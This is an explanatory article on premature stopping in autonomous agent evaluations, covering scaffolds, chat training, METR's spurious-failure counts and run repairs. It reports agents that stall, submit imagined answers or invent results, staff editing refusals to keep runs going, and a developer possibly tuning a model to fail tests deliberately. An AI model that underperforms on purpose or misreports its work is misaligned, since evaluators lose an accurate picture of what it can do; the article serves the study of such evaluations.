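# Premature stopping and check-ins with absent users in autonomous agent evaluations

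## How an autonomous agent evaluation runs and how a run can stop too early

An autonomous agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model works alone on a long task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer, while no one reads or answers its messages. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations to estimate what a model can do, especially whether it could do something dangerous. Much of the published evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

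Premature stopping distorts the results of autonomous agent evaluations. An agent stops prematurely when it quits a task that is unfinished while budget remains. It may ask an absent user for permission, write a plan without carrying it out, or submit its first guess. The run then scores zero, just as it would if the model could not do the task at all. The first agents built on chat models already behaved this way. By late 2026 evaluators also had to worry about the opposite fault, over-persistence, in which an agent continues past the point where it should have stopped or asked.

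### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to do anything else. The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, passes messages and decides when a run ends. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold, taking actions with tools and seeing the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a reply or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or submit an answer. The scaffold executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model never executes anything itself, so if it writes "I will now run the tests" without making a tool call, the tests don't run.

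*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the usual pattern for this loop, in which a model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the conversation. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation for the model to read before its next thought. On question-answering tasks the model had three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the current page, and finish with an answer. Finishing therefore required an explicit action. The model was allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not improve the results.

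Runs have since grown much longer. The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, and its set-up is fairly typical. Each run opens with a 144-word system message, which instructs the agent to work without user input, explains that it is operating a Linux machine through a scaffold, and lists its tools. A user message then gives the task, which is to find the "flag", a secret string in a known format, somewhere on a target system. The model's first output can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, but only the tool call acts on the machine. The scaffold executes the call and returns the result as a new message, and the model produces its next output. This cycle repeats, usually for between 100 and 800 messages.

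When the agent has a candidate flag, it calls a submit tool, and a grader compares the string with the correct answer. In this study the agent could submit any number of times. An attempt ended when the agent found the correct flag, when the conversation exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or when the model had read and written 2.5 million tokens (word fragments), its token budget for the run. Other evaluations allow fewer submissions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* manual page, the standard agent in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, gets one attempt unless the evaluator changes the setting. Each run leaves a score and a transcript, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls and intermediate results.

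### Where a turn ends

A chat model signals that it has finished its turn by emitting an end-of-turn marker, a special token that the user never sees. The program running the model then stops generating text. The documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a family of openly available models, lists two relevant markers. One ends a message in which the model has requested a tool and is waiting for the result. The other ends the turn, and the model emits it when it has finished responding to the user's message, with or without using tools.

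A turn is everything a model outputs before control passes back to the user or the scaffold. Inspect's settings use the word more narrowly, for a single model output. Bolin notes that a Codex agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Each Codex turn ends with a message to the user, which is often the answer to the original request and sometimes a follow-up question. Both end the turn with the same signal, so a program that checks only the signal cannot tell them apart.

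Simple scaffolds check only the signal, or something equivalent to it. A minimal agent loop in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Agents* guide calls the model, adds the output to the history and checks it for tool calls. It executes any it finds and repeats, or exits if there are none. A sample loop in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documentation works the same way, returning any output that is not a tool request as the final response. Neither loop checks whether the task is complete. This is sensible for a chat product, because a user is there to read the message and can reply if the work is unfinished.

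Inspect's standard agent works around the problem by treating only a call to the submit tool as the end of the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it does this because models sometimes write that they are about to call a tool and then fail to call it. When the model's output contains no tool call, the agent sends a continue message, an automatic user message telling the model to go on.

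### Four endings for one task

In an invented example, a program that exports customer records to a file silently drops some of them, and the agent's task is to find out why and fix it. A human expert would need about two hours. The code has two separate faults, and the second shows up only after the first is fixed. The agent has a command line, a file editor, a submit tool and a budget of two million tokens. The scaffold is the simple kind, which ends the run when the agent submits or when an output contains no tool call. The grader then runs hidden tests on the code as it stands and gives one point if all of them pass and zero otherwise.

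In the first ending, the agent reads the code, reproduces the error and locates the first fault, using 60,000 tokens. Then it writes, "I've found the cause. The export skips the last record of every batch. Shall I go ahead and fix it?" This is a check-in, a message that asks an absent user for confirmation, information or further instructions. The message contains no tool call, so the scaffold ends the run. The grader tests the unrepaired code and gives a score of zero, with 97% of the token budget unused.

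An agent can also stop too early by describing how to do a task instead of doing it. For example, it might open three files and then write a five-step repair plan that includes the corrected function in a code block. The correction may be right, but nobody is there to copy it from the message into the file. The message contains nothing for the scaffold to execute, so the scaffold ends the run, the grader tests the unchanged code, and the score is again zero.

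In an early submission, the agent does make a tool call. It fixes the first fault and calls submit without running the program again. The scaffold passes the code to the grader, as designed. The second fault remains, so the hidden tests fail and the agent scores zero with most of its budget unused. A continue message would not have helped, because scaffolds send one when a tool call is missing. An evaluator who allows several attempts could have reported the failure to the agent and let it try again.

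In the last ending, the agent stops after writing a progress report. It fixes the first fault, runs the program, notices that records are still missing, and summarizes what it has done and what remains to do. It makes no further tool call, so the simple scaffold ends the run. The half-repaired code fails the hidden tests, and the score is zero. In a scaffold with continue messages, the agent may answer each one with another summary until the tokens run out. One model in the UK AI Security Institute's study wrote, after running through the options it could think of, that "it's appropriate to end this session", and thanked the reader for taking part.

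### Refusals, spent budgets and real inability

An ethical refusal can look like premature stopping, since in both cases the agent stops with budget remaining and scores zero. The cause is different, because a model refuses over what the task asks for, such as an attack on a server, and the debugging task above gives it no such reason. The UK AI Security Institute separates the two as "hard refusals" and "eventual soft refusals". In a soft refusal, the model attempts the task and then disengages by declaring it impossible, giving the user directions, asking for help, or summing up its progress and calling no more tools. Most of these cases are premature stopping, so calling them refusals is a little misleading. METR (2024) also lists ethical refusals, waiting for confirmation and describing the work as separate items among the failures it considers easy to fix.

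Software detects some refusals automatically. Anthropic's interface attaches a stop reason to every response, with different values for a finished turn, a tool request, a refusal, a response that hit its length cap and a full context window. Inspect can retry a response that a content filter blocked, and it handles this separately from a missing tool call. But both detect a refusal only when a filter has stepped in. If a model declined in ordinary text, the response would look like a normal finished turn. One model in the institute's study typically refused through the submit tool, entering variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" instead of a flag, so a count of tool calls would have included those refusals as activity.

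Running out of budget is the reverse of premature stopping, because the scaffold cuts the agent off while it is still working. Evaluators can cap the time, messages, tokens or cost of a run, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* guide warns that graders still score a run that hits a cap, nearly always as incorrect. The number of tokens left is usually enough to tell the two cases apart, but a separate cap on the length of a single response can cause confusion. If that cap cuts off a tool call partway through, a poorly written scaffold may find no complete call to execute and end the run, which makes the agent seem to have stopped on its own. Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher cap. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of agent failures drawn from 55 studies, also lists "Stopping Too Early" separately from conversations that grow too long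 for the model to take in.

Inability is much harder to separate from premature stopping. In the clear case, the agent uses all two million tokens looking for the second fault, never finds it, and scores zero. METR's examples of real limits include wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept and trouble using information from earlier in the run. But an agent can also get stuck and give up with 90% of its budget left. That counts as premature stopping, but more work might not have helped, so a single run can involve both an early stop and a lack of ability. A transcript shows that the agent stopped, but to learn whether stopping caused the failure, an evaluator has to get the agent to continue and see whether the score changes.

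### Why a harmless question is expensive here

In a chat, asking "shall I go ahead?" is polite and often sensible. The user can type "yes" and the work resumes a few seconds later, or they can correct a misunderstanding before the model overwrites anything. In an unattended run, nobody reads the question. The model can get an answer only if the scaffold provides a channel for one. Inspect has an optional tool for this, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Intervention* guide describes for runs that a person is monitoring. Without such a channel, the question ends the model's turn, and in a simple scaffold that also ends the run.

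Long tasks make this worse because they give the agent more chances to end the run with a check-in. If each output independently had a 1% chance of being a check-in, an agent would get through 10 outputs without one about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but through 200 outputs only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A habit that a chat user would hardly notice would then end roughly seven out of eight of the longer runs. These figures are only illustrative, since real agents need not check in at a constant rate.

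The headline figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and a run that ends with an unanswered question counts as a failure in the estimate unless somebody catches it first.

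## 2022 to 2023: assistants trained to reply in short turns are put to work as agents

The usual explanation for premature stopping is that the first agents ran on models trained to write one good reply to a person and then wait. On this account, a chat model learns where a reply ends, what kind of reply scores well, and that somebody will answer it. Published training methods make this plausible, but much of the link to agent behaviour is inferred.

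### What chat training rewards

After its initial training, a language model continues text, and nothing in particular makes it stop. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Later chat assistants used variants of the method.

In the first stage, supervised training, GPT-3 learned to reproduce example replies that about 40 contractors had written, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. If each reply in the training text ends with an end-of-turn marker, the model learns to emit the marker where a human writer would have stopped. In a dialogue, that point comes after an answer, a list or a question, and never after two hundred tool calls. Ouyang and colleagues do not discuss the marker, so this explanation is an inference from how supervised training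 works.

Preference training comes next. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's.

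Finally, the language model is trained against the reward model. It receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where each pull has one payout. A penalty for drifting far from the supervised version presumably also preserves the stopping points the model has already learned.

The reward model in this procedure scores only the text of a reply, without running commands or checking files, so a tidy plan or an offer to continue can earn full reward even if the model has done none of the work. Replying with text alone is often right for a model without tools. If a user asks it to fix a program, the best it can do is write out the correction and explain where it goes. Once a scaffold gives the model a file editor, that reply is a failure because the model could have made the correction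 itself.

Agents probably act as if someone will answer because their training included dialogue data, in which a person's message follows nearly every reply. InstructGPT is weak evidence for this explanation, since chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in its preference data.

### The trouble with explaining questions

Later experiments support the claim that single-reply rewards favour answers that look complete. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for the immediate reply with rewards that account for later turns. To calculate the latter, they had another language model play the user for a few more turns, then scored the resulting conversation for task success, efficiency and engagement.

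In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One possible reply is a full function that makes several assumptions, such as deleting common words. Another is a question about what the user wants. An AI judge that rated the immediate reply for helpfulness favoured the full function, but the forward-looking reward scored the question much higher. On a document-editing task, models trained with the forward-looking reward also produced better documents in fewer tokens than models trained with immediate rewards.

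This is good evidence about complete-looking answers, and it fits agents that describe the work or submit too early, but it doesn't fit check-ins well because it suggests that ordinary preference training should make models ask fewer questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that human labelers may likewise prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question, because they never see the question's benefit. When the researchers instead based preferences on the answer the user eventually received, scores on ambiguous and unambiguous factual questions rose by 4 to 5% across three base models.

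In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that 13.77% of the preferred replies in one widely used preference dataset contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. They also found that a set of Llama models asked clarifying or follow-up questions, or acknowledged what the user had said, less often after training on human preferences. The rate fell by an average of 7.0% under one common training algorithm and 12.1% under another.

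So agents probably don't ask questions simply because preference training rewards questions in general, though it may still contribute to their requests for approval. A clarifying question replaces an answer, whereas "shall I go ahead?" usually follows a plan that already looks complete, so a labeler has little reason to mark it down. Developers may also deliberately train models to ask before changing a user's files. Neither explanation comes from an experiment.

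The work on clarifying questions also assumes that the user will reply. In a study with 201 participants, Wu and colleagues found that their question-asking model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The same training could easily make an unattended agent worse, because the run could end whenever the agent asks a question that would have been useful if someone were there to answer.

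### What the first agents did

In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to stealing a student's login through a fake email.

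The agents fully completed 9 of the 48 attempts. The table of results gives a short reason for each failure, and several describe premature stopping. In the fake-email task, one agent "narrates steps without doing them". Another, assigned to write a new language model agent, "gives advice rather than trying to solve the problem itself" before getting stuck in a loop. One gave up after a single invalid command, and one stopped looking for account credentials after one guess. An agent looking up the result of the 2022 Austrian presidential election didn't scroll far enough and decided to wait until the results were out.

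But these agents also sometimes kept going when they should have stopped. Eight of the failure descriptions mention a loop in which the agent repeated actions that did not work. Other agents invented results or misread error messages. Fixing the early stops alone would not have made the agents of 2023 capable.

When a model stopped because it refused on ethical grounds, the staff overseeing the runs edited the refusal into a promise to plan the task, which was usually enough to keep the model going. The fake-email attempt needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions. This is an early sign that a stop, in this case a refusal, can depend on a few words of output.

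Assistant training may have taught agents useful skills along with unhelpful stopping habits. Kinniment and colleagues tested a pre-release GPT-4 and the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks, but this is only suggestive because the agents' memory limits also differed.

### "Lazy" code in late 2023

In late 2023 many programmers complained that GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's new version of GPT-4, was lazy. When asked for code, it would write part of it and leave a comment such as "…add logic here…" in place of the rest. It was describing work instead of doing it, within a single reply to a user who was present to see it.

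*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark for the problem from the coding tool Aider. It has 89 tasks taken from nine popular Python projects. In each, the model must move a function out of a class in a large file, which is tedious but not difficult. A program then checks that the file is still valid Python, that the function is in its new place, and that the function contains about as much code as before. The size check catches a model that replaces code with a comment.

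Models using Aider had written each edit as a block of text to find and a block to replace it with. Aider then switched to unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. An older GPT-4's score also rose, from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too large for it to read.

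Aider's developer suggested that diffs make the model write as if a program, rather than a person, will read the output. This fits the chat-training explanation, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The rise from 20% to 61% means about 36 more tasks passed, but only eight fewer tasks had lazy comments. Unless the model often left out code without saying so, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as edits that the software could apply correctly.

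Telling the model in the prompt that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the score in both formats. In January 2024 OpenAI released a version intended to reduce "laziness", but Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported worse results with diffs. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found the April version even more prone to laziness.

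### Other possible causes

Chat training is one possible reason an agent stops early. An agent might also stop because it cannot do the task, because it wrongly concludes that the task is impossible, because its training episodes were short, or because a long conversation degrades its behaviour. These causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

| Proposed cause | When agents should stop | What should reduce it |
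|---|---|---|
| Chat training | After any text that would make a good reply | Rewards for finished tasks |
| Weak capability | Where they get stuck, mostly on hard tasks | A more capable model; extra time should add little |
| Doubt that the task is solvable | After obstacles, often calling the task impossible | Assurance that a solution exists |
| Short training episodes | Around the length of those episodes | Longer episodes |
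| Long contexts | As the conversation grows, whatever the progress | Shorter or summarized histories |

Weak capability explains much of what happened in 2023, but it explains the behavior of later models less well. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write 104 complete software libraries from descriptions, with no human input after the first message. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not call the finish tool in 84.5% of tasks, compared with 1.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's figure includes runs that timed out, but a review of individual cases found that it often stopped to ask something like "should I proceed?" GPT-5 scored 21.7%, compared with 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, despite strong results on other coding tests.

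The same results suggest that long contexts were not the main cause. GPT-5 stopped after an average of 78 turns per task, less than half of Claude Sonnet 4's average of 181.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing repeated runs on two benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, in which agents submit work repeatedly and keep their best score. It matched each run that ended early with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, so a model that stopped early had usually not reached its limit. This evidence is strong but observational, because the runs that continued may have differed in some way the matching missed.

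Capability matters more in some other evaluations. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents as advocates for patients, found that 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent called finish with required work still open. It concluded that the agents mainly "do not find the route", and that a larger budget was unlikely to help those that stopped early.

Doubt about whether a task is solvable could explain some of the 2023 failures, such as the agent that wrongly concluded its phone-service credentials were invalid. It explains the AutoLab results poorly, because when agents there chose to stop, 86.7% of their final messages claimed that the work was complete. Experiments in mid-2026 directly tested both this explanation and the effect of context length.

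Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested the effect of short training episodes in a controlled experiment, reported in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained copies of one small model to imitate a stronger agent's work at a command line, using the same examples each time but cutting them off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. With eight attempts per task, the resulting agents succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times, respectively. Successes in which the agent hit an error and recovered rose from 61 with the shortest examples to 83 with the longest.

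Dang and colleagues conclude that short examples cause premature termination and very long ones cause over-persistence. The improvement in recovery is clear, but they infer the early stopping from success rates and some transcripts and did not count early stops. On one text-editing task, the agent with the shortest examples took the most steps, 28 per run against 13 for the next. Their agents also learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error.

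### Rewarding the finished task

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks changes what the model is rewarded for. The model works in a scaffold for as many steps as it needs, and it is rewarded only when a test checks the result. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which covers the training of a 35-billion-parameter agent, argues that the reward has to cover the complete run because premature stopping "may look fluent while failing the task".

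A common form of this training makes several attempts at one task and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose an agent attempts the debugging task from the previous section eight times. Three attempts pass the hidden tests and score 1. The other five score 0, two because they work to the end and fail, and three because they stop to ask "shall I go ahead?" The average is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing attempt scores 0.625 above the average, so training makes its outputs more likely. Each attempt that stopped to ask scores 0.375 below, so training makes its outputs, including the question, less likely. Because an attempt that stops at an unanswered question never passes, while one that continues sometimes does, the habit of asking should fade over thousands of tasks.

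If all eight attempts fail, they receive the same whole-task reward, so training does not single out the ones that gave up. A hasty submission that happens to pass also gets the same reward as a carefully checked one. Whole-task rewards should therefore work better against check-ins and unexecuted plans than against early submission.

There is little direct evidence of how training affects premature stopping. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) tracked RepoNavigator, an agent for code repositories, and found that its number of tool-calling turns held steady or rose during reinforcement learning, most clearly in the smallest model. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trained agents to operate computers, runs became 33 to 45% shorter at the same level of performance because the agents learned to make several tool calls at once. Run length is evidently a poor measure of persistence, and neither result includes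 a count of premature stops before and after training.

Comparisons across the years suggest that the behaviour changed form. On AutoLab in 2026, 66% of runs still ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the time budget, but agents tended to stop just after handing in work. In *BABA-Bench*, only 3% of early finishes came from agents that had done nothing. Unresolved runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) more often ran out of time than ended early, with 79% hitting the 90-minute limit.

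Rewarding models for whole tasks should produce roughly this pattern of less narration and more early submission. But developers also changed the models' size, data and scaffolds over the same period, so how much reinforcement learning contributed still has to be inferred. The change was also uneven, as GPT-5 was still stopping to ask for permission in late 2025.

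## 2024: METR classes the behaviour as a spurious failure and counts it

In March 2024 METR published guidelines on elicitation, which means work on prompts, scaffolds or training to bring out what a model can do. The guidelines class most early stops as spurious failures and tell evaluators to fix them before settling on a score.

METR gives this advice because it wants the score to measure the capability someone could reach with a moderate amount of extra work on the model. Someone who stole the model could retrain it, as could an employee of the developer. Even if nobody can get at the model itself, thousands of users will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail these particular tests while keeping the underlying skills, which is harder to do when the testers are trying to make the model succeed.

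In a companion protocol, METR connected the problem to chat training. It expected models to do very poorly without elicitation, because developers tune them to be helpful assistants and not to work alone with large token budgets. The protocol converts an agent's results into a task length, and METR thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. An agent that scored low because it kept asking for permission could therefore look safe when it wasn't.

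### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR sorts the causes of failed runs into three classes. The evaluator practises on development tasks and takes the score from separate test tasks, which have different rules.

| Class | Definition | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks and says little about capability | Submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
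| Real failure | Has no obvious fix | Forgets the goal | Make a good-faith effort to improve the agent | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Has an easy fix for some tasks that may do harm on others | Checks every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Improve the agent without tailoring it to these tasks, or choose to patch | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to patch |

On the development tasks, the evaluator finds the most important causes of failure, works on them and runs the agent again. The evaluator can stop repeating this after dealing with every spurious failure and every other major type, or after the top five causes if new types keep turning up. The evaluator then runs the test tasks and reads every run that fell short of the best score. An outside reviewer should be able to check from the same transcripts that the evaluator classified each remaining failure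 correctly.

Keeping the development and test tasks separate stops the evaluator from fitting the agent to the tasks that decide its score. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks as a warning that this has happened anyway. METR's later *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also describes a held-out suite of 83 test tasks and a separate suite for work on the scaffold.

The invented agent from earlier found one fault in an export program and asked, "Shall I go ahead and fix it?" Under these rules, the evaluator could answer "yes" and let the run continue, or add a sentence to the prompt and start again. If the agent then fixed the first fault but missed the second, it would fail, and that failure would probably stand. The rules also allow the evaluator to count the interrupted run as a success, but that would be a mistake here because the agent had not yet found the second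 fault.

### Where METR files the early stops

METR's list of spurious failures covers nearly every form of premature stopping. One group of refusal-like failures includes ethical refusals, false claims of inability (for example, an agent with web access says that language models can't use the internet) and "laziness". A lazy agent does part of the task and suggests that someone else finish it, or only describes what finishing it would involve.

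Another group of spurious failures comes from wrong assumptions about the situation. The agent may wait for confirmation, approval or more information, or assume that it is an assistant and that a human is doing parts of the task. It may also try to ask a human for clarification, which METR classes as trying to use a tool that doesn't exist. METR's list also includes agents that write instructions for a human to follow, and agents that still have plenty of tokens but give up or settle for an easier version of the task.

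According to METR, one cause of spurious failures is that the best disposition for a product differs from the best disposition for an evaluation. The fix is supposed to change the model's disposition but not its skills.

METR classes giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff rather than a spurious failure. Quitting a task early and dropping an approach early call for different fixes. In an evaluation where unspent tokens earn nothing, an agent without a good answer has little to lose by continuing, so "keep working while you have budget" is good advice for almost any task. There is no such general rule for when to drop an approach. More persistence would help an agent that abandons a sound repair after one error message, but it would hurt an agent that is searching for a password in the wrong file. METR also lists the opposite fault, pursuing an unpromising strategy for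 too long, as a tradeoff.

An evaluator can't always separate the two faults. An agent may drop the only approach it has thought of and then submit a guess, which involves both. To reduce hasty submission, METR suggests telling the agent how many tokens remain and reminding it to check its answer. Too much emphasis on checking may lead the agent to use its whole budget on it, which METR gives as an example of a tradeoff.

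### The GPT-4o count

In August 2024 METR applied the classification to an agent built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. The evaluation used 77 tasks in 30 families. They ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute, to removing near-duplicates from a large body of text, which takes almost a day. A simple scaffold gave the agent a command line, Python and a submit tool. The agent attempted each task ten times and did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, although the error bars were wide.

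Trained annotators then read 152 of the failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It also gave each mistake one of 17 more specific labels, and the five most common covered about three quarters of the runs:

| Most important mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 | 28% |
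| Bad plan | 25 | 16% |
| Early return | 18 | 12% |
| Bad code | 15 | 10% |
| Misread the result of an action | 12 | 8% |

METR uses "early return" to mean early submission, in which the agent submits an answer without enough evidence and long before its tokens run out. At 12%, it was a substantial cause of failure but far from the main one. If the 152 runs were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave the true share uncertain, between about 8% and 18%. Even if every early return was spurious, early returns made up at most 23% of the spurious mistakes, so most of the mistakes METR considered easy to fix were of other kinds.

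The count probably misses some early stops, because each run got only one label. A run in which the agent reasoned badly and then submitted too soon could have been labelled as bad reasoning. Check-ins and descriptions of the work don't appear in the top five labels. If METR gave them separate labels, neither can account for more than 12 of the 152 runs.

In one example, the task was to recover a word from its SHA-256 hash. A hash is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse, so the only way to find the word is to hash guesses and look for a match. The agent wrote a sensible program to try every combination of up to five lowercase letters, about 12 million in all. It ran the program once and then submitted "fence", which METR describes as a random answer after a single attempt at one of the easiest tasks. The agent had already written a function that computes hashes,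 so it could have tested "fence" with about one more line of code.

### Patching ten failed runs

METR labels a failure "spurious" when it predicts that an easy fix exists, and it ran a small experiment to test this prediction. It chose ten failed runs, across five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. For each run, the researchers rewound the environment to the point of the mistake and had the model propose several next actions. They took the first one that didn't contain the same mistake, let the run continue, and repeated the procedure whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

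Unsupported conclusions overlap with early returns but are not the same. The agent that submitted "fence" did both. In a cryptography task, the agent wrote out code to decrypt a message, then submitted an imagined flag without following its own plan. That conclusion was unsupported, but the agent may have been short of budget, since it had just received an update on its token use and called this its "final attempt". If so, the run would not count as an early return. An agent can also jump to an unsupported conclusion mid-run and carry on working.

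The experiment does not show that 40% of early returns are recoverable. With ten runs, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, and METR took the runs from tasks where it already knew spurious failures were likely. If 40% of the 18 early returns were recoverable, repairing them would have turned about seven of the 152 failures into successes.

There is also no control group. METR notes in its protocol that success can vary a lot between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, so some of the ten runs might have succeeded if the researchers had rewound them and accepted whatever the model did next. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from removing the mistake and how much from a second chance.

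Three of the six runs that still failed did so because the agent repeated the same action, or slight variations of it, until it ran out of tokens. Stopping early had hidden this weakness in those runs. METR suggests that better scaffolds or a little training could address some of these failures. The loops could also be classed as spurious and patched, but each further patch makes the agent less like any that actually ran by itself.

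### o1-preview and o1: the scaffold matters more

METR's earlier measurements had suggested that improving the scaffold would make little difference once a model was well trained. METR (2024) ran several agents on 195 fairly easy tasks. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before any training to follow instructions, and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

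OpenAI's o1 models, trained to reason at length before answering, did not fit this pattern. METR had only two weeks to test them. According to OpenAI (2024), it received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the later version on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview scored below models that were already public. However, both seemed better than those models at making plans, giving advice and writing code in one step.

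METR therefore changed the scaffold to suit the o1 models, for example by having them advise other models and by choosing among several options at each step. With these changes, the agents performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in METR's ordinary scaffold. This comparison slightly favours the o1 models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got no tailored scaffold and the models taking the advice contributed to the agents' results. The changes for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models. METR judged that only a small proportion of the remaining o1-preview failures reflected fundamental limits, and OpenAI reports that METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do.

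A few months later, METR tested an early version of the full o1. In the baseline scaffold, it again seemed to do worse than a public model. In a tailored scaffold, which included a choice among six options at each step, it performed about as well as people with a two-hour limit per task. Even then, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were likely spurious. METR didn't know what format the model had learned for tool calls during training, which probably hurt the model's performance.

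The rise in the spurious share of failures, from 51% for GPT-4o to about 70% for o1, does not show that o1 stopped early more often. OpenAI gives incorrect tool use as its example of a spurious failure and does not count early submissions or check-ins separately. The share would also rise if a stronger model had fewer real failures and the same number of spurious ones.

The o1 results do support METR's general worry about testing a model as it arrives. A few days of work raised o1-preview's performance from below that of the public models to level with the best of them. An evaluator who used only the basic scaffold would have underestimated the model OpenAI was about to release.

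### Does a repaired run overstate ability?

Nearly all of these repairs raise the score, and an obvious objection is that the agent did not complete the task, since a person stepped in when it went wrong. Knowing when to stop, when to check and when an answer is good enough is arguably part of the ability that the evaluation should measure. An agent that needs a person to stop it submitting bad answers is less capable, and less dangerous, than one that doesn't.

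METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method may overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly treats some failures as spurious. The rules also favour higher scores. METR says that researchers' discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, and it regards a significant drop as evidence of gaming. An evaluator who suspects that a success is spurious may alter and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug or a fresh human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. METR worries that a developer with an interest in a low score could otherwise explain away its model's successes.

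Repairing only the failed runs can distort the score a great deal, and the choice of repair matters even more. If an agent always submits a hasty guess that is right 25% of the time, its raw score is 25%. If it worked properly, it would succeed 40% of the time. An evaluator who fixes the habit but reruns only the failures keeps the correct guesses and gets a score of 25% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%, which is higher than the agent could reach by working properly every time. An evaluator who counts each hasty failure as a success gets 100%. Only an evaluator who fixes the habit and reruns everything, including the successes, gets the correct score of 40%. METR's guidelines permit, or at least don't rule out, all three approaches for spurious failures.

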